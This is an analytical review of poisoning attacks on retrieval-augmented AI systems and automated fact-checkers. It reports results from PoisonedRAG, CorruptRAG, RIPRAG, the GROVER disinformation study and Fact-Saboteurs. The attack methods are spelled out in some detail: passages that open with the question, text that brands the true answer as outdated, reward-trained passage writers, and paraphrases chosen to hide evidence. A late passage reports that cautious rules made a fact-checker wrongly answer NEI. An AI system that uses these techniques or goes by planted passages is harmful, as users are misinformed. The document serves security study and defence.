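The attacker writes *I* first. A language model writes a draft of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and the attacker checks whether a model given only this draft produces that answer. If not, the language model writes another. Finding a draft that worked took 1.6 attempts on average for Natural Questions and 2.7 for MS MARCO. In the black-box version, *S* is the question itself. A planted passage about the Harrow Street bridge would begin with the question of when the bridge opened and then describe a ceremony in 1948. An attacker with the retriever's parameters can instead optimize *S* with HotFlip.

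On MS MARCO, putting the question in front of the false text raised the success rate from 57 to 91 percent.

### What the 97 percent depends on

In its best-known result, PoisonedRAG got a model to give the attacker's answer to 97 percent of test questions from Natural Questions, by planting five passages per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. The test used 100 questions with short factual answers, and GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each. The answering model was PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023 and has since withdrawn. The success rate was also 97 percent when GPT-4 was the answering model.

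These rates come from a program that checks whether the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. When people read GPT-4's answers, they counted 92 percent as successes. In one case, the planted passage mentioned an alternate universe, and GPT-4 answered that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in that universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality.

Corpus size made little difference. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate for the same questions was still 95 percent. The planted passages appeared in the results for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who tested the system on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

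The number of passages that the model reads matters much more. The system gave the model five, and 96 percent of them were planted, so the model often saw no genuine evidence. The prompt also included an instruction to answer from the passages. A system that follows such a prompt should give the false answer, so the 97 percent result mainly shows that the attacker controlled the top five passages.

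Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five passages were planted. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Even a single planted passage changed about half of the answers, although four genuine passages accompanied it. But a genuine passage doesn't necessarily contain the answer. Suppose the corpus has two passages that correctly date the bridge's opening to 1931, and many others that mention the bridge without a date. If the planted passages rank first and the two correct ones come next, the model reads the following:

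| Passages returned | Planted | False date | True date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Top 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

If the attacker plants five passages, retrieving ten passages instead of five guarantees that half are genuine. The true date then appears, but the false one still appears more than twice as often. If no passage in the corpus gave the true date, the five extra passages would not contradict the false one. If the attacker plants only one passage, the top five already include both passages with the true date, and the next five give no date.

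Zou and colleagues found that the success rate falls slowly as *k*, the number of retrieved passages, rises above the number of planted passages. With 50 retrieved passages on HotpotQA, only about a tenth of the text was planted, but the attack still succeeded for 41 percent of the questions.

### A single passage that calls the truth outdated

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allow the attacker only one passage per question in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Most of the 50 questions they checked from Natural Questions had fewer than three relevant passages in a normal top five, so PoisonedRAG's five passages easily outnumber the genuine evidence.

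The CorruptRAG attack assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer and that this answer will appear in the text the model reads. The planted passage begins with the question, then presents the correct answer as an outdated error and the false answer as confirmed by recent data. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, uses a fixed template for these statements, while another, CorruptRAG-AK, uses a language model to rewrite them as more natural text.

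The planted passage gives the model a reason to discount the genuine evidence. If old sources have the wrong date, according to the passage, then two newspapers that give the date as 1931 seem to confirm it. This trick is more plausible for facts that change, such as who runs a company, than for the date a bridge opened. A model that considered whether a fact could become outdated would have reason to reject many of these passages.

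Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 questions from MS MARCO. Each attack could plant one passage per question, and the model received five passages. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, question in front | 55 | 57 | 69 | 61 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimized prefix | 48 | 54 | 59 | 55 |
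| Prompt injection | 72 | 77 | 87 | 64 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 87 | 94 | 92 | 85 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 86 | 92 | 96 | 88 |

CorruptRAG-AK's advantage comes from the wording of its passages, because the retriever returned 99 percent of them and nearly as many, 97 percent, of those from the simpler version of PoisonedRAG. The order of a passage's parts also matters. On Natural Questions, moving the question from the beginning to the end of the passage lowered CorruptRAG-AS's success rate from 97 to 78 percent, even though the retriever returned the passage equally often.

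In the paper's own results, one PoisonedRAG passage was enough to produce the attacker's answer for 48 to 69 percent of the MS MARCO questions. These results don't support the paper's claim that PoisonedRAG is effective only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. CorruptRAG's fixed template is easy to recognize. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned reranker stopped nearly all attacks that used the template but was less effective against the more natural version.

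### A corpus with more correct answers

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, compared 13 attacks and seven defenses. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a particular false answer, and six to make the system refuse to answer. The benchmark uses five question-answering datasets and two expanded versions of each. For every target question, one expanded version adds five passages with the correct answer, and the other adds 30. GPT-4o mini answers from the top five retrieved passages.

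Most attacks worked well on the original datasets, but most largely failed on the expanded ones. The table gives success rates in percent, with the number of correct passages added per question at the top.

| Attack | Natural Questions, 0 | 5 | 30 | MS MARCO, 0 | 5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, question in front | 62 | 11 | 3 | 81 | 30 | 8 |
| Prompt injection, question in front | 94 | 16 | 8 | 90 | 33 | 10 |
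| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 | 14 | 0 | 76 | 7 | 2 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 50 | 20 | 96 | 66 | 44 |

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that CorruptRAG-AS is the attack that remains effective on the expanded datasets, but their results show that it is CorruptRAG-AK. The added passages pushed almost all of the CorruptRAG-AS texts out of the top five.

These results exaggerate the protection that a well-stocked corpus would give. GPT-4o mini wrote the added passages for the exact questions under attack, and each begins with the question, as the planted passages do. The defender is using the attacker's method to get passages into the top five. An operator can't do this without knowing which questions an attacker will choose, and genuine articles about a popular topic rarely start with a user's question. Still, the experiment supports the view that data voids make an attack easier.

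The added passages also made the planted ones that the model still read less effective. With five correct passages added on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG filled 48 percent of the top five, or between two and three places, but succeeded only 11 percent of the time. In Zou and colleagues' test, two planted passages out of five succeeded 76 percent of the time, but the other three often lacked the correct answer, whereas here the other passages usually stated it. CorruptRAG-AK filled only 40 percent of the places and succeeded 50 percent of the time, so its wording also helps against strong contradicting evidence.

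The rates are also lower because a weaker model wrote the planted passages. With passages written by GPT-4o mini, PoisonedRAG reached 62 percent on the original Natural Questions, compared with the published 97 percent. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, the rate rose to 84 percent with the same answering model. The published result can no longer be replicated exactly because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2.

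On the original Natural Questions, most attacks remained highly effective with up to 30 retrieved passages because few of the additional passages contained the correct answer. Retrieving more passages therefore protects a system only if the corpus has enough correct evidence to fill the longer list. Of the seven defenses, the filter TrustRAG worked best, but it often discarded genuine passages and made the system less accurate.

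### Several attackers, one question

More than one attacker may target the same question. Two companies might each want a chatbot to recommend their product, and rival campaigns might plant conflicting claims about the same candidate. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attack methods against one another. In each round, they used at least two methods to promote different false answers to the same question. They rotated the answers among the methods so that none benefited from an easier one.

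They give each method *i* a strength θ*_i* based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The table shows four of the seven methods. GASLITE is Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, and AdvDecoding generates readable text meant to rank high.

| Method | Success alone (%) | Success in contests (%) | Strength θ |
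|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2 | 57.7 | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimized prefix | 84.2 | 12.3 | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, question in front | 73.8 | 7.6 | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0 | 10.6 | −0.14 |

According to the formula, GASLITE would beat the simpler version of PoisonedRAG about 87 percent of the time. AdvDecoding was much weaker than either version of PoisonedRAG when used alone, but it did better than the simpler one in contests.

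Success rates have to fall when attackers compete, because a factual question usually gets only one answer. If seven equally strong methods competed in groups of two to seven, with each group size equally common, each would win at most about 22 percent of its contests. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG did much worse than that, mainly because most of its passages no longer reached the model. They almost filled the top results when it was the only attack, but in contests better-optimized passages pushed most of them out. GASLITE's advantage depends on access to the retriever's parameters, which an outside attacker may not have.

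Attackers can interfere with each other even when they haven't anticipated the exact wording of a question. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each question, used five to prepare the attacks and tested them on the other five. PoisonedRAG with an optimized prefix succeeded 87.4 percent of the time when it was the only attack. In contests with other attacks, its success rate was 7.3 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the simpler version. A prefix tuned to particular wordings seems to lose its advantage when both the wording and the competition change.

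Competition between attackers doesn't necessarily protect users. The contest measures which attacker's false answer the model gives, and the user is misinformed in either case.

### How models resolve conflicting evidence

CorruptRAG shows that models don't simply side with the majority of passages. They usually gave the attacker's answer when one planted passage appeared alongside four others, even when some of those four gave the correct answer. The number of planted passages still matters, as PoisonedRAG's results show, but so do how directly each passage states an answer and whether it gives a reason to disregard the others.

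The RAG systems Self-RAG and CRAG check whether retrieved passages are relevant before using them. They lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97 percent to 77 and 78 percent. The planted passages are highly relevant to the question, so a relevance check gives little reason to reject them.

A model can also favor an answer it learned in training over the attacker's. Researchers call this tendency parametric bias, and it is stronger when the learned answer also appears in the retrieved text. Zou and colleagues describe a question about the name of the CH₃COO⁻ ion for which the attacker wanted the answer "sulfate ion". The planted passage mentioned that people typically call it the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave that correct answer. An attacker can reduce the risk by leaving the correct answer out of the passage, but CorruptRAG passages have to include it because they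 describe it as outdated.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, planted PoisonedRAG passages made up 96 percent of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, but GPT-4o mini still answered 27 percent of the questions correctly. AstuteRAG, which has the model write down what it already knows and then merges this with the passages, raised that figure to 39 percent. The attack's success rate fell only from 62 to 58 percent, so most of the gain came from questions where the model had previously given neither the correct answer nor the attacker's.

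Training a model to rely more on its memory would block some attacks but would also defeat the purpose of retrieval. If a company replaces its chief executive after the model's training ends, a genuine news report will contradict what the model learned, just as a planted one would. To distinguish them, the system needs other information, such as who published each report and whether independent sources confirm it.

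Better reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from poisoned passages. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread a false claim over several passages so that the model had to infer the false answer itself. They found that larger models were easier to mislead this way.

### Results on newer models

Most of the figures above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, but the benchmark also tested ten models available in early 2025. On the original Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded against them 54 to 76 percent of the time and CorruptRAG-AK 79 to 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues single out Claude 3.7 Sonnet as markedly more resistant. Its advantage was clearest against planted instructions. The simpler prompt injection succeeded against it 65 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 94 percent for the other models. But PoisonedRAG's false statements succeeded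 56 percent of the time against Claude and 54 percent against GPT-4o. Learning to ignore planted instructions therefore seems to give little protection against planted false statements.

Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *RIPRAG*, attacked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from late 2025. Their attacker plants a passage, asks the target system the question and uses the result to train a small language model that writes better passages. The reward *R* for each passage combines two signals:

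$$R = \lambda\, r_{\text{suc}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{sim}}$$

The first signal, *r*_suc, is 1 if the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. Early attempts almost always fail, so the small model would learn little from this signal alone. The second, *r*_sim, rewards passages that resemble the question and contain the false answer. λ sets the relative weight of the two signals.

The table gives success rates in percent against DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with one planted passage per question. The complex retriever combines several search methods.

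| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, simple retriever | PoisonedRAG, complex retriever | RIPRAG, simple retriever | RIPRAG, complex retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26 | 23 | 38 | 52 |
| HotpotQA | 43 | 39 | 56 | 55 |
| MS MARCO | 17 | 15 | 35 | 49 |

PoisonedRAG's 17 percent on MS MARCO is far below the 55 to 69 percent that one such passage achieved in the CorruptRAG experiments. The newer model explains only part of this difference, because three much smaller models in the same setup with the simple retriever gave the false answer to only 23 to 35 percent of the questions. The rest must come from other differences between the experiments, such as the reranker that Xi and colleagues added.

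RIPRAG achieves its higher rates only if the attacker can repeatedly plant passages in a live system and query it. This is realistic for a website that quickly indexes users' posts, but the many failed drafts could alert the operator.

There is less evidence on models from 2026. The Global Disinformation Index's audit included Claude Sonnet 5, but its topics had few reliable pages that contradicted the claims, so it provides little evidence of how the model handles conflicting sources.

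### Blocking answers, shifting opinions and one-sided evidence

Some attackers only want to stop a system from answering. A company might want a chatbot to avoid discussing a product recall. Attackers can plant text that contains an instruction to refuse or that makes the evidence seem inadequate. Users may not suspect an attack, since "I don't know" is the proper reply when a system lacks evidence.

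In the benchmark, three blocking attacks on known questions succeeded 59 to 87 percent of the time on the original Natural Questions, but at most 5 percent of the time with five correct passages added per question. Prompting also worked better against blocking than against false answers. InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer and to use its own knowledge if they don't. It reduced the success rate of one blocking attack from 87 percent to zero, but that of PoisonedRAG only from 62 to 57 percent.

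Other blocking attacks respond to a trigger in the question, such as a company's name, so the attacker doesn't need to know the full question. Their success depended strongly on the retriever's similarity measure. On Natural Questions, Phantom never succeeded with cosine similarity but succeeded 97 percent of the time with the dot product. AgentPoison succeeded 99 percent of the time with cosine similarity, but its trigger is an optimized string that ordinary users have no reason to type.

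Attacks on opinions are harder to measure because the questions have no single correct answer. A researcher has to judge whether the answer's overall stance has changed, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did for answers about Harry Potter. The benchmark leaves out two of these attacks, FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, because their results depend heavily on the topic.

An attacker may also want answers that are biased against a group of people. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes an attack named BRRA that plants plausible but biased documents. The attack then turns the system's biased answers into new documents and plants those too, so the bias can reinforce itself.

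A planted passage can be entirely true. Suppose a user asks whether replacing the Harrow Street bridge was a good decision, and an attacker has planted five accurate passages about cost overruns. If those are the five passages retrieved for the model, it gets no information about the safety problems that made the replacement necessary. Checking each passage for errors would not reveal the attack, because the passages mislead only by what they leave out.

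## Hidden and planted evidence against trained fact-checkers

An attacker who targets a question-answering system can choose almost any false name or date as the answer. A fact-checker trained on FEVER has only three possible verdicts (Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Info, or NEI), so each claim has just two wrong ones. Suppose someone claims that the Harrow Street bridge opened in 1948, but a newspaper article in the corpus gives the year as 1931. The correct verdict is Refuted. To get the claim marked Supported, an attacker can plant a page that gives 1948. If avoiding Refuted is enough, the attacker can remove the year from the article to get NEI.

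Competing evidence also matters more in fact-checking than in question answering. A claim is Refuted only if the corpus contains evidence against it, so a planted page has to outweigh at least one true sentence. The corpus has no decisive evidence for or against an NEI claim, so a planted sentence that supports or refutes it has nothing to outweigh.

Researchers first studied these attacks in 2022, on fact-checkers that used fine-tuned models such as BERT. Those systems are outdated, but the experiments established planting and camouflaging as the two basic attacks on evidence.

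### Generated articles

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) planted articles written by GROVER, a language model that generates news stories from a headline and a website address. They used each claim as the headline and wikipedia.com as the address. GROVER wrote ten articles per claim, adding 995,829 documents to the 5.4 million in FEVER's copy of Wikipedia.

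The experiment used three high-ranking FEVER systems, CorefBERT, KGAT and MLA. Each finds Wikipedia pages about the people and things named in the claim, ranks the sentences on those pages and passes the best ones, normally five, to a verifier. A planted document was included with these pages if it mentioned the same people and things as the claim. The experiment therefore assumes that an attacker can get a document past the page search, and mainly tests the sentence ranking and the verifier.

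The main test covered only refuted and NEI claims, because the attacker can give GROVER such a claim directly and get text that supports it. The table shows accuracy in percent. "One sentence" means the verifier read a single planted sentence, while "no limit" means it read as many as the retriever selected.

| System | Refuted, no attack | Refuted, one sentence | Refuted, no limit | NEI, no attack | NEI, one sentence | NEI, no limit |
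|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 74.0 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 72.1 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| KGAT | 72.5 | 48.6 | 42.5 | 69.0 | 19.5 | 15.6 |
| MLA | 78.7 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 31.9 |

CorefBERT's accuracy on both kinds of claims together fell from 73.05 to 28.59 percent, worse than random guessing among three labels. Most of the changed verdicts became Supported, as the attacker intended. With one planted sentence, accuracy still fell to 34.80 percent. However, the attack used more text than that one sentence, because the retriever could pick it from ten articles.

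Most of the accuracy loss came from what the planted sentences stated, rather than from the genuine evidence they may have displaced. Du and colleagues tested this by replacing the planted sentences that KGAT had retrieved with random sentences from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on refuted claims and 7.7 points on NEI claims with the random sentences, compared with 30.1 and 53.4 points with the planted ones.

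Giving the verifier more genuine sentences did not help it resist a planted one. KGAT lost 23.9 points on refuted claims when one of five sentences was planted, and 23.7 when one of ten was. Many of the extra sentences were probably irrelevant to the claim, since most FEVER claims depend on a single sentence.

### Why NEI claims are easier to attack

All three systems lost far more accuracy on NEI claims than on refuted ones, although the retriever returned planted sentences about equally often for both. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of competing evidence and compare it to data voids on the web.

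But Supported is arguably the right verdict on many of the attacked NEI claims. If the only relevant sentence states that the actor Tilda Swinton is a vegan, a person following FEVER's annotation guidelines would also label that claim Supported. This verdict counts as an error because accuracy is measured against the label from before the attack. The losses on refuted claims are better evidence of a weakness in the verifier, because for those claims it often also had a true sentence that contradicted the false one.

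MLA's stronger results on refuted claims seem to come largely from its retriever, which its developers trained to reject irrelevant sentences from the right page. Under attack, planted text made up 50.1 percent of the sentences this retriever returned, compared with 62.5 percent for KGAT's. When Du and colleagues swapped the two retrievers, KGAT's verifier improved from 42.5 to 49.9 percent on refuted claims, and MLA's fell from 71.8 to 23.4 percent. On NEI claims, MLA's verifier did better than KGAT's with either retriever. MLA's verifier may also have done worse on refuted claims after the swap because it had adapted to the kind of evidence its own retriever supplies. The paper doesn't report results for the mixed pairs without an attack, so this explanation remains untested.

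### Comparison with text by people

Du and colleagues also collected 74 million English-language news documents that shared keywords with the claims and added them in place of the generated articles. CorefBERT's accuracy fell only to 70.4 percent. The system found a news document for 99 percent of claims, but news text made up 17 percent of the sentences it selected, compared with 65 percent for GROVER's text.

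The experiment does not support the paper's broad conclusion that synthetic disinformation misleads fact-checkers more than false content written by people, because nobody selected the news articles for being false or for supporting the claims. One claim was that Starrcade, a wrestling event, began in 1988, which few journalists have reason to write. The comparison does show an advantage of generated text, since an attacker can produce it for any claim, however obscure.

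People had trouble recognizing the generated sentences. For 1,000 claims, crowd workers each saw five pieces of retrieved evidence and marked those they thought a machine had written. They caught 23.6 percent of the generated sentences, and 48.6 percent of the sentences they marked were generated. At least half of the sentences retrieved under attack were planted, so if the workers saw a similar mix, they did no better than chance. The workers had no special training, and GROVER dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how well an experienced editor would do or how hard current generated text is to spot.

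The attack also worked on scientific claims. On SciFact, a collection of claims checked against research abstracts, it cut the VeriSci system's score for labeling abstracts correctly from 51.0 to 25.6. The attacker's task was easy there because the 21,963 generated documents outnumbered the 5,183 genuine abstracts. Another system's accuracy on refuted claims about COVID-19 fell from 83.8 to 69.4 percent.

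In a second attack, Du and colleagues added a paraphrase of the false claim to genuine Wikipedia articles, which reduced the CorefBERT verifier's accuracy to 32.6 percent. Adding the exact claim reduced it to 4.8 percent.

### Four ways to describe an attacker

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, extended the research from planting to camouflaging. They describe an attack on evidence along four dimensions:

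| Dimension | What varies |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the attacker camouflages true evidence or plants false evidence |
| Constraints | Whether the attacker can replace text or only add it, and how much of the original content has to stay |
| Capabilities | Whether the attacker needs a retriever, a verifier or a text generator to prepare the attack |
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker has the defender's own retriever or a substitute, and how much of the training data |

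These dimensions distinguish kinds of attackers that a single accuracy figure would combine. Someone with an editor's account can replace a sentence on a Wikipedia page, while someone who wants to contradict a newspaper usually has to publish elsewhere. In all of the experiments, the attacker lacks the defender's verifier and trains a simpler one as a stand-in. Access to the defender's retriever made little difference. One camouflaging attack reduced accuracy on supported claims to 39.6 percent with that retriever and to 43.1 percent with a weaker one of a different design.

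### Camouflaging by omission

A camouflaging attack can leave every sentence in the corpus true. One of the methods, called "omitting paraphrase", works in four steps:

1. The attacker's retriever finds up to five sentences that are most relevant to the claim.
2. A paraphrasing model, which does not see the claim, writes 20 versions of each sentence.
3. The retriever scores each version against the claim, and the attacker keeps the one with the lowest score.
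4. The attacker replaces the original sentence with this version.

If *R* is the retriever's score, *c* the claim and *X* the set of paraphrases, the attacker chooses

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in X} R(x, c)$$

Paraphrases often omit details, and the score falls most when the missing detail is the one the claim is about. One false claim is that the real name of the music producer Murda Beatz is Marshall Mathers. The Wikipedia sentence gives his real name, Shane Lee Lindstrom, and his birth date and hometown. The chosen paraphrase says only that Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario. An editor would find nothing false in it, but it no longer refutes the claim.

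Sometimes every paraphrase keeps the crucial detail, so a second method, "omitting generate", uses GPT-2 to write a new sentence that continues from the original. It again keeps the candidate with the lowest score. This hides more evidence, but the new sentence may be false or fit poorly with the rest of the page. The table shows KGAT's accuracy in percent under these and other attacks.

| Attack | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
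|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| *Camouflaging, by replacing text* | | | |
| Word substitution with BERT-Attack | 50.7 | 59.7 | – |
| Look-alike characters, chosen to lower the retriever's score | 25.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Omission by paraphrase | 51.0 | 54.3 | – |
| Omission by new text | 29.9 | 46.8 | – |
| *Planting, by adding text* | | | |
| Rewritten evidence | – | 38.4 | – |
| New supporting sentences | – | 42.0 | 32.2 |
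| Du and colleagues' articles | – | 42.5 | 15.6 |

When the attacker replaced evidence with new text, 88 percent of the verdicts that changed became Not Enough Info (NEI). The attack affected supported claims more than refuted ones. Schuster and colleagues found that a "not" in a FEVER claim often predicts the label Refuted, so a likely reason is that a verifier can still use this clue when the evidence is gone.

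### Rewriting a refutation as support

The most effective planting attack on refuted claims starts from the sentence that refutes the claim. It masks the words that matter most to the verdict and has a second model fill the gaps so that the sentence agrees with the claim.

Abdelnabi and Fritz trained the second model on true claims with their genuine evidence, because no dataset pairs refuting sentences with versions rewritten to support the same claim. They masked the important words in the evidence and trained the model to restore the original sentence, given the claim. The model thus learned to fill gaps with words that support whatever claim it receives, and it does the same when the claim is false.

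For the attack, the attacker takes the two most relevant sentences and masks the 13 most important tokens in each. The model writes 60 versions, and the attacker's stand-in verifier *V* picks the one it considers most supportive:

$$\tilde{s}^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}} V(\text{Supported} \mid c, \tilde{s})$$

One false claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Wikipedia describes it as an American Spanish-language network owned by Comcast. The rewritten sentence changes "Spanish-language" to "English-language" but leaves most of the surrounding information correct, which makes the false part more credible.

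This attack reduced accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2 to 38.4 percent, even with the original sentence still in the corpus. Accuracy fell only to 51.2 percent when the attacker skipped the selection step and used the first version the model produced. The retriever returned 94 percent of the rewritten sentences, probably because they kept much of the wording of sentences it already ranked high. Adding a single sentence reduced accuracy to about 44 percent.

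The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how a user will word the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz prepared attacks for one wording and tested them on paraphrases. They used only claims for which paraphrasing alone had not changed the verdict. Under attack, accuracy on refuted claims was 40.5 percent with the original wording and 39.1 percent with the paraphrase.

### Replacing text and adding it

Camouflaging had almost no effect when the attacker could only add text. Accuracy on supported claims was 88.8 percent when the paraphrase was added next to the original sentence, almost the same as without an attack, but 51.0 percent when it replaced the original. The simpler version of the rewriting attack worked about equally well either way, with accuracy on refuted claims at 51.2 percent after adding text and 49.2 percent after replacing it.

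The two attacks rely on opposite retrieval scores. The attacker chooses a camouflaged sentence for its low score, so adding it does not stop the retriever from returning the original. A planted sentence has a high score and reaches the verifier together with the original, and the verifier then often follows the planted one.

A second copy of the true evidence can therefore defeat camouflaging, and an attacker may have to alter every source that contains it. Camouflaging looks easier on FEVER than it would often be in practice, because FEVER has a single source and few evidence sentences per claim. Planting is more practical on the open web, where almost anyone can publish a page but few people can edit someone else's.

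### How much did copied claims contribute?

Abdelnabi and Fritz criticize the GROVER attack because the generator copied the claim word for word in about 20 percent of cases. Such copying makes the attack unrealistically simple, and an attacker may not know the claim's exact wording in advance. Du and colleagues, who reported the figure, acknowledge that copying could inflate the losses and that the verifier was wrong more often on these claims, but they maintain that this does not change their conclusions.

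The arithmetic supports them, because even if copying alone made all of those verdicts wrong, they would account for at most 20 of the 44 points that CorefBERT lost. The attack's other advantage was its size. It planted ten articles per claim, whereas Abdelnabi and Fritz planted two sentences.

Their own generator, a version of GPT-2 trained on claims and supporting evidence, excludes exact copies of the claim. It did best when trained on only a tenth of the data, lowering KGAT's accuracy on refuted and NEI claims together to 25.1 percent, compared with 28.9 percent under the GROVER attack. With less training, GPT-2 wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly, so being close to the claim helped this attack too.

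### True claims are hard to refute

Neither team had much success turning Supported verdicts into Refuted ones. The attacker first needs a counterclaim to give the generator, and automatic methods produced poor ones. For the claim that Bessie Smith was a singer, one method proposed that she was a vegetarian, which does not contradict the claim. Du and colleagues then wrote counterclaims by hand for 100 supported claims, but accuracy rose from 92 to 93 percent after the attack. GROVER sometimes generated text that confirmed the original claim, perhaps because it had learned the facts in training.

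Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims for 150 supported claims and lowered accuracy to a limited extent. Some of the failed attacks are more worrying than the successful ones. In one, the true claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. The verifier received the original evidence along with three planted sentences stating that Columbia Pictures had released it. The verdict was still Supported, and its probability fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

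Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that this apparent robustness arises because the verifier looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignores the rest. That would explain why one false sentence can make it accept a false claim, while three cannot make it reject a true one. FEVER's training data may contribute, because it has 80,035 supported claims and only 29,775 refuted ones, and the models never trained on contradictory evidence. The experiment does not separate these causes from the effect of facts the verifier has memorized.

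### When NEI is the right answer

NEI can be a reasonable verdict after a camouflaging attack. If a paraphrase has removed the only mention of Murda Beatz's real name, the corpus no longer refutes the claim, and a careful person would also answer NEI. But if the attacker has only inserted invisible characters, a person can still read the evidence, so NEI is a mistake. Accuracy scores count both as errors.

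Conflicting evidence is harder to judge because FEVER has no label for it. Its annotators used NEI when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle a claim. Those claims came without evidence, so for training Thorne and colleagues paired each one with a random sentence or one from the most similar page. A verifier trained this way learns to associate NEI with irrelevant text, not with two relevant sentences that contradict each other. The results of the rewriting attack fit this explanation, since only 1.8 percent of the verdicts it changed became NEI.

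There is a good argument for a verifier answering "not enough info" (NEI) when one sentence calls Telemundo a Spanish-language network, another calls it an English-language one, and nothing shows who wrote either. The verifier has no sound basis for choosing between them. NEI at least avoids endorsing a false claim, and an operator can send such cases to a human fact-checker.

One objection to answering "not enough information" (NEI) whenever sources disagree is that an attacker could block any verdict by planting one contradiction. Conflicts are also common without an attack. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched the web for evidence on 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated clearly true or false. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of them, or 19 percent, and the human-confirmed part of the dataset contains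 287. The NEI rule would leave all of these claims undecided.

With a separate label for conflicting evidence, the operator would know why the system had reached no verdict. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims, includes such a label, which also covers claims that mislead by leaving out context. Its baseline classified each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and reported a conflict if it found both supporting and refuting evidence. Only about 10 percent of the conflicts it reported were correct, even with evidence chosen by annotators, because it often mistook background information for a refutation.

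Newer systems built on language models handle conflicting evidence in different ways. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reserve NEI for missing or partial evidence and tell the model to report an unresolved conflict, however often one side is repeated. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) weighs each piece of evidence by its quality and labels ties Refuted to avoid endorsing unsupported claims. This tie-breaking rule makes it harder for an attacker to promote a false claim but easier to discredit a true one.

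Caution also causes errors when nobody is attacking. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checker that changes a verdict to NEI if the model's assessment of the passages does not support it. With evidence chosen by annotators, the system wrongly answered NEI for 34 claims that were supported or refuted, even though it had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. In those 33 cases, the model had chosen NEI 15 times, and the safety rules had overturned a definite verdict 18 times. On the claims from AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65 percent.

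## Poisoned evidence against language-model fact-checkers and agents

Fact-checkers built on large language models take more steps to reach a verdict than the systems trained on FEVER did. InFact, which won a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, has a language model turn the claim into questions, write search queries for each one, answer it from the results and combine the answers into a verdict. DEFAME, a similar system, plans each search around what the earlier ones found instead of following a fixed list of questions. Both also write a justification for the verdict. Researchers call systems that plan their own searches "agentic".

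Agentic fact-checkers may resist planted evidence because they investigate more than one question about a claim. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a passage in which Connery's friends confirm the letter, but an agentic system also searches for where the story first appeared, which the passage doesn't address. That search leads to Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple.

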